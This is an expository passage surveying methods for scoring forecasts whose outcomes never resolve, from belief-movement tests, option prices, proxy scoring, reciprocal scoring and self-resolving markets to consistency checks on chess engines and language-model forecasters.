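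Augenblick and Rabin proved that for any sequence of estimates and any probability short of certainty, there is some set of possible outcomes, and some process by which news arrives, under which a rational judge will produce exactly that sequence with at least that probability. No amount of movement in the estimates can therefore show that the judge is irrational unless the tester knows something about their scale. Tests that look only at the pattern of changes, such as whether rises tend to follow falls, don't solve the problem because they ignore scale. They cannot distinguish a wild series of probabilities from the same series in dollars, which may be rational. Shiller's 1981 bound got around this by assuming that past dividends showed how uncertain investors should have been.

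Probabilities can be tested because their scale is built in. They must lie between 0 and 1, and the number *p* determines the variance of the yes-or-no outcome, which is *p*(1 − *p*). For other quantities, the judge has to report the variance separately. The general rule is then

expected sum of squared changes in the estimate = expected fall in its variance

Suppose the system estimates benefits of $50 million with a standard deviation of $30 million, or a variance of 900 (in millions of dollars squared). If next month's estimate will be either $60 million or $40 million, the squared change is 100, so the variance should fall to 800 on average. A system whose estimates kept moving this much while it always reported a standard deviation of $30 million would be inconsistent. With its estimate of $1 million, the judge in the oscillating example would have to report a standard deviation of roughly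 $100 billion or more from the start.

An evaluator can use known limits on the outcome, instead of its variance, to bound the expected total movement. If benefits must lie between zero and $100 million and the first estimate is $1 million, the expected total movement is at most (100 − 1) × (1 − 0) = 99. A single jump from $1 million to $99 million adds 98² = 9,604 to the total.

The theorem applies to probabilities and dollar values even if they never resolve, but the foundation can do much more with a series of probabilities. It could ask for the probability that benefits will exceed $50 million, or for the probabilities of several ranges. Augenblick and Rabin show that the equality also holds when one adds up the movement and the uncertainty reduction across all the ranges. This approach loses some detail, since the foundation would not notice a change from $1 billion to $1 trillion if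 both fell in the top range.

### Whose expectation?

Like any test of the martingale property, this one assumes that the judge's expectations match observed frequencies. If her starting probabilities are wrong, that assumption does not hold, and she can fail the test even if she updates correctly.

Suppose a judge gives 70% to each of a large set of claims, 90% of which prove true. She then learns the answers and updates perfectly, to 1 or 0. Her average movement is

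0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.081 + 0.049 = 0.13

Her uncertainty has fallen from 0.21 to zero, so she appears to move far too little. If only half of the claims had proved true, her movement would have been 0.29, and she would have appeared to overreact. In both cases, her only error was reporting 70%. When the true answers are never revealed, the same distortion builds up slowly as the evidence moves her reports toward the true frequency.

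Small errors in a judge's starting probability have little effect on the test result. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, judges who started at 60% when the right figure was 50% failed the test about as often as rational judges did.

The test can also pass a judge who should fail. A judge who updates correctly on evidence about the wrong thing will pass, because her beliefs are consistent with each other. Adding the true answer to the end of each series exposes many such judges, but the foundation doesn't have the true answers.

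Augenblick and Lazarus found a way to separate a wrong starting point from faulty updating. If updating is correct, excess movement up to resolution cannot on average exceed the larger of *p*² and (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the starting probability. For a start at 0.7 the limit is 0.49, so expected total movement is at most 0.21 + 0.49 = 0.70, however wrong the 0.7 was. Stopping before resolution can only reduce the total. If the foundation's system exceeded this figure on average across many programmes, noise or faulty updating would have to be part of the reason.

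### Beliefs inferred from option prices

This limit came out of a study of the stock market. In a 2017 draft, *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations*, Augenblick and Lazarus began to ask how much market prices can move if investors are rational. They used options, contracts whose value depends on the level of a share index on a fixed date. The prices of many options can be used to calculate what investors would pay today for $1 that they receive only if the index ends in a particular range. Comparing these amounts for two neighboring ranges gives an implied probability that the index will end in the lower one, assuming it ends in one of the two.

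Interest rates affect both prices equally, so they cancel out. Attitudes to risk do not. Investors value an extra dollar more when the market has done badly, so they pay more for a claim on the lower range than its probability alone would justify. If a dollar is worth φ times as much there, then

implied odds = φ × investors' real odds

A wrong starting probability also multiplies the odds by a constant, which is why one theorem covers both problems.

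In the example of two coin tosses, suppose a dollar is worth three times as much if both come up heads. The implied probability starts at 0.5 instead of 0.25, rises to 0.75 after one head and falls to 0 after a tail. Its average movement is 0.3125 and its initial uncertainty is 0.25, so a test that treated it as the investor's belief would find excess movement even if the investor were rational.

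Augenblick and Lazarus proved that this distortion has a limit. If the implied probability starts at *q* and the real one at *p*, expected excess movement is at most (*q* − *p*) × *q*, or 0.125 in the coin example. As φ grows, *p* shrinks toward zero and the limit approaches *q*². No constant aversion to risk can explain expected excess movement above *q*². For example, if φ is 9 and the implied probability swings between 0.9 and 0.1, the investor's real belief swings between 0.5 and about 0.01, and a rational person's belief still wouldn't swing that much often.

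They applied the bounds to options on the S&P 500 index from 1996 to 2018, with ranges five percentage points wide. They estimated the noise from minute-by-minute prices on thirty days and subtracted it, which removed about a third of the excess. Implied beliefs still moved 123% more than their initial uncertainty. This could be explained only if an extra dollar were worth about 55 times as much in one range as in the range just above it, and the lower end of the statistical margin was nearly 10 times. For several pairs of ranges, no ratio was high enough to explain the movement. But the excess was by far the largest in 1996–2000 and absent in 2016–2018.

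This test assumes less than Shiller's did. Interest rates and the amount of risk can change freely, and only φ has to stay constant during the life of an option, which was at most a year. In most of Augenblick and Lazarus's simulations, letting φ change had little effect, because a rational investor cannot expect her own valuation of a future dollar to keep swinging back and forth. In the market data, excess movement was related to signs of overreaction but not to a measure of changing risk aversion. The joint-hypothesis problem remains, but defenders of rational pricing now have to explain large swings in attitudes to risk over weeks or months. A later version, *Excess Movement in Option-Implied Beliefs* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2025), concluded that the index itself is significantly too volatile.

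### Weak and strong evidence

Stock-market research often finds that people overreact to new information, while laboratory psychology experiments mostly find that they underreact. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) traced much of the difference to how informative the evidence is. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. If both decks are equally likely at the start, the correct probability equals the share of the more common suit. For example, if 55% of the cards in one deck are spades and 55% in the other are diamonds, a spade has a 55% chance of having come from the first deck.

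In a March 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that people switch from overreacting to underreacting once the evidence is more than about 64% accurate. On their fitted curve, a card that should move someone from 50% to 51% moves her to about 52%, while one that should move her to 90% moves her only to about 83%. Earlier experiments had missed the overreaction because they hadn't tested weak enough evidence. None of the 21 papers surveyed had a comparable test with accuracy below 60%.

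The proposed explanation is that people can usually tell which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat it as closer to medium strength than it is. Consistent with this, the effect was larger in people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking and shrank as participants gained experience. Basketball fans showed the same pattern when they estimated a team's chances in a hypothetical game. They overreacted to a basket in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to one in the fourth.

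Nobody knows how strong each piece of market news is, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time left until the outcome as a proxy. Today's news is weak evidence about where the S&P 500 will be in three months but strong evidence about where it will be tomorrow. Far from the outcome, implied beliefs moved much more than uncertainty fell. In the last two weeks of an option's life, they moved by the right amount or too little. Betfair prices followed the same broad pattern, which explains how their average could look almost rational.

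The foundation should therefore compare movement with uncertainty reduction separately for months with little news and months with major results, since a single average could hide both overreaction and underreaction. If its AI system resembles people and markets, it is more likely to overreact than underreact, because most monthly news about a question with no end date is weak evidence. Researchers have since run the movement test on AI agents.

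## Letting a later, better-informed judgment stand for the truth, 2021–2024

Tests of belief movement don't measure accuracy. But even if a question never resolves, somebody may later know more about it. Reviewers who assess a research programme five years from now will have more results to go on, and the foundation could score today's reports against their estimates.

This can work because of the martingale property. If a later judge is rational and knows everything an earlier judge knew, the earlier judge should expect the later probability to equal her own on average. In the earlier panel example, scoring against the panel's yes or no led a judge with a belief of 0.7 to report 0.75. Suppose the foundation instead scores her against the probability a rational person would hold after hearing the verdict. Her expected squared loss is then 0.059 if she reports 0.70 and 0.061 if she reports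 0.75, so she does better by reporting her actual belief.

### Proper proxy scoring rules

Lehmann traces *proper proxy scoring rules* to a 2017 paper by Witkowski and co-authors. These rules apply a proper scoring rule to an estimate that replaces the outcome, such as the average of other people's forecasts. With squared error,

expected loss = (report − expected proxy)² + variance of the proxy

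A forecaster can affect only the first term, so she does best to report what she expects the proxy to be. This is her real belief only if the proxy is *unbiased*, meaning its expected value, given what she knows, equals her belief. If she expects the proxy to be 0.1 too high, she will add 0.1 to her report. Noise in the proxy is less harmful. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to the forecasters' errors, they add the same amount to everyone's expected loss and leave the ranking of forecasters unchanged over many questions.

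An average of equally informed colleagues is usually biased in this sense. Suppose half of all programmes prove worthwhile, and each forecaster has a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. A forecaster with favorable evidence believes 0.7. A colleague will report either 0.7 or 0.3, and she should expect that report to be 0.53 on average. The expected average of a hundred such colleagues' reports is also 0.53, so she has a reason to move her own report most of the way back to 0.5.

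The bias shrinks if the reference judge combines the colleagues' evidence instead of averaging their conclusions. She should expect a judge who has seen ten colleagues' evidence, but not hers, to give about 0.65, and that figure approaches 0.7 as the judge sees more evidence.

According to Lehmann, Witkowski and co-authors acknowledged that their rules do not fully guarantee honesty. The rules may still improve forecasts. In a 2025 study of unlikely events, Atanasov and co-authors found that forecasts made under proxy scoring were more accurate than those made without an incentive, and about as accurate as those made under Brier scoring.

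### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses a panel of skilled forecasters as the proxy for the truth. An organizer divides people with strong track records into two teams that cannot communicate with each other. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, she can best predict its median by looking for the truth herself.

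A forecaster might also expect the other team to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They can answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if they all agree. Agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the modeling, and expects that anyone who does it will get the same answer, the only equilibrium is for all three to answer 500 million.

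Private knowledge is a harder problem. A forecaster who finds an important article in a rarely read language has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other team will miss it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. A large team doesn't help if none of its members read the language. Their formal model avoids the pull toward a shared starting point by assuming that forecasters initially consider every value equally likely.

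In their first experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities about a month ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale, where lower is better. The last column covers forecasts of the whole range of possible values.

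| Group | Error in best estimate | Error across the range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scoring against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat the control on both measures. It matched ordinary scoring for best estimates but was significantly worse across the range.

Lehmann points out that the participants in this experiment were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who were not predicting theirs in return. The participants had reason to think the superforecasters were much better than themselves, and the superforecasters were competing to match real outcomes. The result therefore supports using a skilled panel as a proxy when the panel has an incentive to be accurate. It provides less evidence about what happens when nobody's pay depends on the truth.

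The second experiment used two teams, each with about a dozen experienced forecasters. In August 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Specifying immediate adoption with everything else unchanged isolates the effect of the policy. Forecasters asked only how many people would die if there were a mask mandate might give a high number because governments are more likely to adopt mandates in severe epidemics.

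The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected the largest benefit, more than 40,000 fewer deaths in 2020, from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders. In a survey afterward, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs. They estimated the average difference at 15%.

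In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity, as a supplement to measures of accuracy.

### How a self-resolving market works

Reciprocal scoring keeps the teams apart, so neither can build on the other's evidence. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters report in sequence instead, so that the last one knows the most. The market works as follows:

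1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier predictions, combines them with her own evidence and reports a probability.
2. After each report, the market stops with a fixed probability α.
3. When it stops, the final prediction, *r*, takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last *k* participants receive a flat fee. The organizer pays everyone else for how much their prediction improved on the previous one, as judged by *r*.

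The score for a prediction *q* is the *negative cross-entropy* between it and the final prediction:

*r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*)

This is the logarithmic score averaged over the two possible outcomes, using the final prediction as the probability of "yes". A participant's payment is her own score minus the score of the prediction before hers.

If the organizer wants 25 reports on average and a flat fee for the last five participants, α should be 0.04. Each participant then has an 18% chance of receiving the fee. She doesn't know whether she will get it, so she has a reason to prepare her report as if it will count.

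Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo assess a programme that starts at 0.5, and only the last of them receives the flat fee. Each has independent evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Ada's evidence is favorable, so she reports 0.7. Ben's is unfavorable and cancels hers out, so he reports 0.5. Cleo will report 0.7 or 0.3, depending on her evidence. If the market stops after her report, Ada and Ben earn these amounts, which the organizer can multiply by any sum of money:

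| Cleo's prediction | Ada's payment | Ben's payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | −0.26 | 0.26 |

For example, if Cleo reports 0.7, Ada earns 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.08.

Ben considers Cleo's two predictions equally likely, so he expects to earn 0.087. He could instead pretend that his evidence was favorable and report 0.84. Cleo would believe him, and her final prediction would be 0.93 or 0.70, but Ben's expected payment would fall to 0.030. His lie would raise her prediction, but her own evidence would keep it from rising enough to make the lie profitable.

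### When telling the truth is an equilibrium

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under these conditions:

- Participants are rational, share the same starting beliefs and care only about their expected payment, and everyone knows this.
- Different evidence leads to different beliefs, so later participants can infer from a prediction what its author saw.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one participant's evidence says nothing further about another's.
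- Everybody's evidence is at least slightly informative, but nobody's is conclusive.
- Enough participants report after each person whom the market scores.

For evidence like Ben's, their formula guarantees honesty if at least six people report after him, although one was enough in the example. More people are needed when participants can have many slightly different kinds of evidence, because one kind is then easier to pass off as another.

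Their own example shows that a participant can raise her score by lying when the last judge has too little evidence. The starting probability is 0.5. The first participant's evidence will move her estimate to either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second participant's evidence can change the odds by only about 1%. If the first participant believes 0.49 and reports it, the second will also report about 0.49, and the first will score −0.693. If she claims 0.99 instead, the second will believe her and report about 0.99, and the first will score about −0.055. The false report scores higher because two confident predictions that agree score better than two uncertain ones.

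Now suppose so many well-informed people follow her that the final prediction is almost certain to be right. Her claim of 0.99 would score about −0.01 if the answer is "yes" and −4.6 if it is "no". She thinks "no" is slightly more likely, so her expected score is −2.35 if she lies and still −0.69 if she is honest.

The organizer could prevent such lies by hiding her report from the reference judge, for instance by running two separate markets and scoring each against the other. But this would bring back the temptation to hedge toward the starting probability. Both temptations weaken as the reference judge gains independent evidence. Each of two markets would collect only half of that evidence, so Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single market.

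### The bubble objection

An ordinary prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In a self-resolving market, a contract pays the final prediction, such as 70 cents if the market ends at 0.7. Lehmann discusses the objection that such a contract has no fundamental value, unlike a share that pays dividends, and could therefore become a bubble. If traders expect the market to end at 90 cents, it makes sense for them to pay 80 regardless of the evidence, and their purchases help push the price toward 90. A manipulator can exploit this, because traders who bet against him can't rely on the true outcome to pay them.

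Lehmann mentions real markets from 2019 in which people bet on whether published findings would replicate, and the organizers settled the bets at final prices. He does not regard these markets as evidence that self-resolution works. Settling a market at its final price shows only that the organizer can work out what to pay. A test of self-resolution would require traders to know in advance that the final price would determine their pay, since otherwise they might simply bet on the replication. Researchers would also need the replication results to check whether the prices were right.

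Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* tested this more directly, in a laboratory experiment that compared self-resolving markets with otherwise identical ones that resolved normally. Prices were significantly more similar between matching markets than between randomly paired ones, and both kinds of market had practically the same average accuracy. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests that traders adopt a convention of taking the question at face value, because the truth is the obvious thing to coordinate on. This is evidence that bubbles aren't inevitable, but traders might abandon the convention if some of them have a strong interest in the result.

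Srinivasan and colleagues designed their market to make bubbles unprofitable. If everybody reports 0.9 whatever they know, nobody improves on the previous prediction, so everyone after the first participant scores zero. This uninformative equilibrium still exists, but honest participants can expect to earn more. Random stopping also prevents a manipulator from arranging to make the last prediction. If the organizer has *k* trusted people, she can put them at the end, which gives everyone before them a reason to be honest.

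It also matters that the market scores everyone against the same final prediction. If it instead scored each person against someone a fixed, even number of places later, participants could alternate between predicting 0 and 1. Each prediction would then be the opposite of the one before it and match the one it was scored against, earning an unlimited payment.

These arguments show that honesty can be an equilibrium, but not that real traders will choose it. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on their mechanism.

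### When later judges know no more, or share the same error

If Cleo has no evidence and repeats Ben's prediction, the market scores Ben against his own prediction. Starting from Ada's 0.7, he earns 0.087 for reporting 0.5 and 0.057 for reporting 0.84, regardless of his evidence. He should therefore report 0.5 even if his evidence was favorable. His payment now measures how far he moved the prediction and does not depend on the programme.

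A later judge may also have more information but share the earlier judges' error. The COVID-19 forecasters answered two questions that did resolve, on total deaths in 2020 and in 2021. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Under reciprocal scoring, anyone who had foreseen the 2021 figure would have lost money by reporting it. The two teams' agreement about the policies is therefore weak evidence that their judgments were right.

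A later judgment doesn't always improve on an earlier one. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), researchers ran a prediction market on 100 claims and had reliable replication results for 29. The market's starting prices, set by a simple rule based on the original studies' statistical significance, were on the right side of 50% for 76% of the 29 claims. The final prices, after trading, were on the right side for 69%. The difference is only two claims, so it doesn't show that trading made the prices worse, but it doesn't support treating the final price as the truth either.

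When later judges share an error, the method measures how well a forecaster predicts later informed opinion. That measure can still be useful to the foundation if later opinion responds to new results. The foundation should choose later judges who use different data and methods from the system under test. A newer version of the same AI system would be a poor choice, since it may repeat the old one's mistakes. As with the panel, the foundation can also check the later judges' accuracy on questions that do resolve.

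*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design meant to avoid relying on the last judge's opinion. Traders submit evidence as well as predictions. Once the market has collected a set number of items of evidence, it draws the winning answer at random, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports. If the question is which of two language models is better at a task, each item is a test question with its answer, and it supports the models that get it right. Other people can inspect these items, which they can't do with a bare probability. Somebody still has to decide whether each item is sound, so Hossain and colleagues give this job to a language model and let traders stake money to dispute its decisions.

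## Checking AI judgments for contradictions, 2023–2025

A later judgment can replace the true answer only if the later judge knows more. No such judge exists for an AI system that already outperforms everyone who might check it. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues proposed searching such a system's answers for contradictions. For example, a model might give Argentina a higher chance of winning the World Cup than of getting past the group stage.

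In general, if a relation *P* between questions *x*₁, *x*₂, … implies a relation *Q* between their true answers, then answers that violate *Q* include at least one mistake. This also applies to answers that aren't probabilities. The men's 100-meter record can never get slower, so a forecast of 9.50 seconds for 2028 contradicts one of 9.55 for 2040. Software engineers have long used this idea, called *metamorphic testing*, to check programs whose output is too hard to verify directly.

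### A chess engine on equivalent positions

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. Nobody knows the right rating for a complicated position, but the rules of chess determine when two ratings must match:

- Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.
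- Exchanging the two sides' positions makes no difference to the player whose turn it is.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who is winning.
- Making the move that Leela recommends should hardly change the rating, which already assumes good play.

The table shows how often the ratings differed by more than a given amount:

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
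|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but they still appeared in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, so a beginner could see that one of the two ratings was badly wrong.

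An algorithm that repeatedly changed positions to increase the contradiction found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on random questions is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate on questions chosen by an adversary.

Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced its failures by a factor of three to seven. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that Martin and co-authors found the rival engine Stockfish also became much more consistent when it searched deeper. Hu and colleagues gave similar tests to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model rated the two positions within three pawns' worth of each other in at most 10.6% of 500 rotated pairs, and the models often called the rotated positions illegal.

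### Forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions. These models are long out of date, but the results show which contradictions were hardest to remove. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of cases. Its answers to rewordings of the same question differed by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5% of cases. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 53% and 31%.

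The hardest check used Bayes' rule, under which two ways of calculating the chance that a party wins both the presidency and the popular vote must agree. One multiplies the chance of winning the presidency by the chance of winning the popular vote given the presidency, and the other starts with the popular vote. GPT-4 failed 59% of these tests, not much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 69%. The threshold was stricter, though, since a gap of four percentage points between the two results counted as a failure.

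The researchers then told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. This cut its failures on opposites from 11% to 3% but did not make it more consistent in general, since its failures on rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17%.

In the third set of tests, on legal decisions, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, using each suspect's original criminal record and ten altered versions. In 78 cases, or 5%, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. These decisions are inconsistent regardless of who deserves bail, because a further crime should not help a suspect get it.

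A smaller model, trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, predicted whether a state had violated someone's rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the verdict only when the model had been close to undecided. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts.

### Pricing a contradiction

Fluri and colleagues used a separate scale for each check, so they could not say whether a failure on Bayes' rule was worse than one on rewordings. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts all the checks on one scale by treating probabilities as prices. Suppose a model gives 60% to each of two outcomes that cannot both happen. A trader sells the model a bet on each outcome. Each bet costs 0.60 and pays 1.00 if its outcome happens. The trader collects 1.20, pays out at most 1.00 and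 keeps at least 0.20.

If the model's prices never changed, she could repeat the trade forever and her profit would have no limit. Paleka and colleagues therefore let each price move as she trades. If she moves a price from *f* to *p*, she earns ln(*p*/*f*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)) if it doesn't, which is the change in the logarithmic score. The *arbitrage measure* is the largest profit she can guarantee:

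violation = max over new prices [ min over possible outcomes ( score of new prices − score of the model's forecasts ) ]

The scores are totals over all the related questions, and the minimum covers only logically possible combinations of outcomes. In the example, she does best by moving both prices to 0.5. If one of the outcomes happens, she loses 0.18 on that bet and gains 0.22 on the other, so the violation is 0.04. If neither happens, she gains on both. Her guaranteed profit is less than 0.20 because the prices fall as she sells.

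The measure penalizes contradictions more heavily near certainty. If a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the sum is ten percentage points away from 100%, as it is for a model that gives 89% and 1%. The first violation is 0.01 and the second is 0.06, because the second model puts the chance that the event won't happen at 11% in one answer and 1% in the other. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure.

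### Ten checks and how well they predict accuracy

To build the tests, Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All of them resolved in mid-2024. GPT-4o combined them into related sets, such as "A", "B" and "A and B". Other automated steps kept the sets whose parts were relevant to each other and checked that the logical relation held. The researchers then asked the forecaster each question separately.

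The first column of the table lists the ten checks. The next two give the correlation across forecasters between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column shows how often o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed each check on the platform questions.

| Check | What must hold | Correlation, platforms | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures |
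|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
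| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Double conditional | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |

The last check tests the martingale property with questions that a system can answer in one sitting. The foundation could ask today for the chance that a panel will approve a programme, and for the probability that the programme is worthwhile given each possible verdict. The answers don't show whether the system would actually revise its beliefs that way once the verdict arrives.

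Over all ten checks, the arbitrage measure had a correlation with Brier scores of 0.62 for the platform questions and 0.49 for the news questions. A second measure, based on how far the answers lie from what random simulation error would produce, reached 0.85 and 0.66. Part of the correlation reflects general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so the arbitrage measure was only slightly more informative than the exam. The sample of forecasters was small, and with ten checks some high correlations could be due to chance. The results for the two conditional checks are the most credible, since they were strong on both sets of questions.

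### Repetitions on models of 2026

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on a share's next-day return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of every combination, 14 questions in all. They capped the trader's total stake at 1 instead of letting prices move.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. A trader who bought a third of a bet on each of the first two outcomes and sold a third of a bet on either happening would be certain to earn 0.011.

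The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Model rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would distort their Brier scores but not the consistency measure. The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025 that was not among the newest tested. The researchers then used it for most of their further experiments.

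Irrelevant remarks made the model's answers less coherent. Contradictions increased when the person asking mentioned having had coffee, and much more when they mentioned a gut feeling of "around 70%". Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a trading day two, five or ten years away. They measured incoherence in these forecasts, which nobody can score yet, and found an average profit of 0.007 to 0.008.

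*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported more favorable results, with most models already handling mutually exclusive and nested outcomes correctly. However, the way the questions are asked makes a large difference. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared.

### Does forcing consistency improve accuracy?

Theory gives a reason to expect that it would. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. If the model with two forecasts of 60% changed both to 50%, its total squared error would fall from 0.52 to 0.50 if one of the outcomes happened, and from 0.72 to 0.50 if neither did.

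But the theorem covers only the total, and a correction can make an individual forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% cannot be more likely than winning by at least 1%, and the smallest correction sets both forecasts to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, this improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was correct. This would matter to the foundation, which wants one answer and asks the related questions only as a check.

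Paleka and colleagues tried such corrections on GPT-4o mini, replacing its forecasts with the prices their trader would set. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. Training for accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on the outcomes of forecasts reduced arbitrage violations by 15% overall but increased those on negation by 46%.

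Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasons behind the forecasts. They started with GPT-5.1, which could search the web but still contradicted itself. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically missed a total of 1 by about 0.2. They trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on a whole group of related questions and then revise each forecast:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Remaining violations |
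|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | 10–18% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | 47–58% |
| Smallest correction to the numbers | −2.8% | none |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | none |

The two methods that removed every contradiction improved accuracy less than the two that left some. Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement fell to 2.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from combining the evidence that GPT-5.1 had found for different questions. The training used the outcomes of resolved questions, so the foundation could use this method only by assuming that it also works for questions that never resolve.

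### What logic excludes when two judges disagree

The same reasoning applies to contradictions between judges. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two judges who disagree cannot both be perfect, while two who agree on everything could both have any score from 0 to 100%.

Counting the judge's approvals and rejections rules out more possibilities. Suppose a judge approves four of ten research plans and rejects six. Before these totals are known, there are 286 possible combinations of the number of good plans, correct approvals and correct rejections. Only 35 fit the totals. For example, if seven plans are good and only one rejection is correct, the judge must have rejected five good plans and approved the other two.

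Corrada-Emmanuel uses such counts to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks every possible answer key. If no key would put both judges at or above the minimum, at least one must be below it. The alarm doesn't show which one, and it assumes that a correct key exists.

Comparing two judges item by item gives a simpler limit, because whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel lists 25 comparisons of chatbot answers judged both by the people who built a benchmark and by GPT-4. The verdicts differ on 11 of them, so the judges made at least 11 mistakes between them, and one of them made at least six. If they had agreed on all 25, the minimum would have been zero, however many mistakes they shared. This is a serious gap when both judges are similar models with similar faults.

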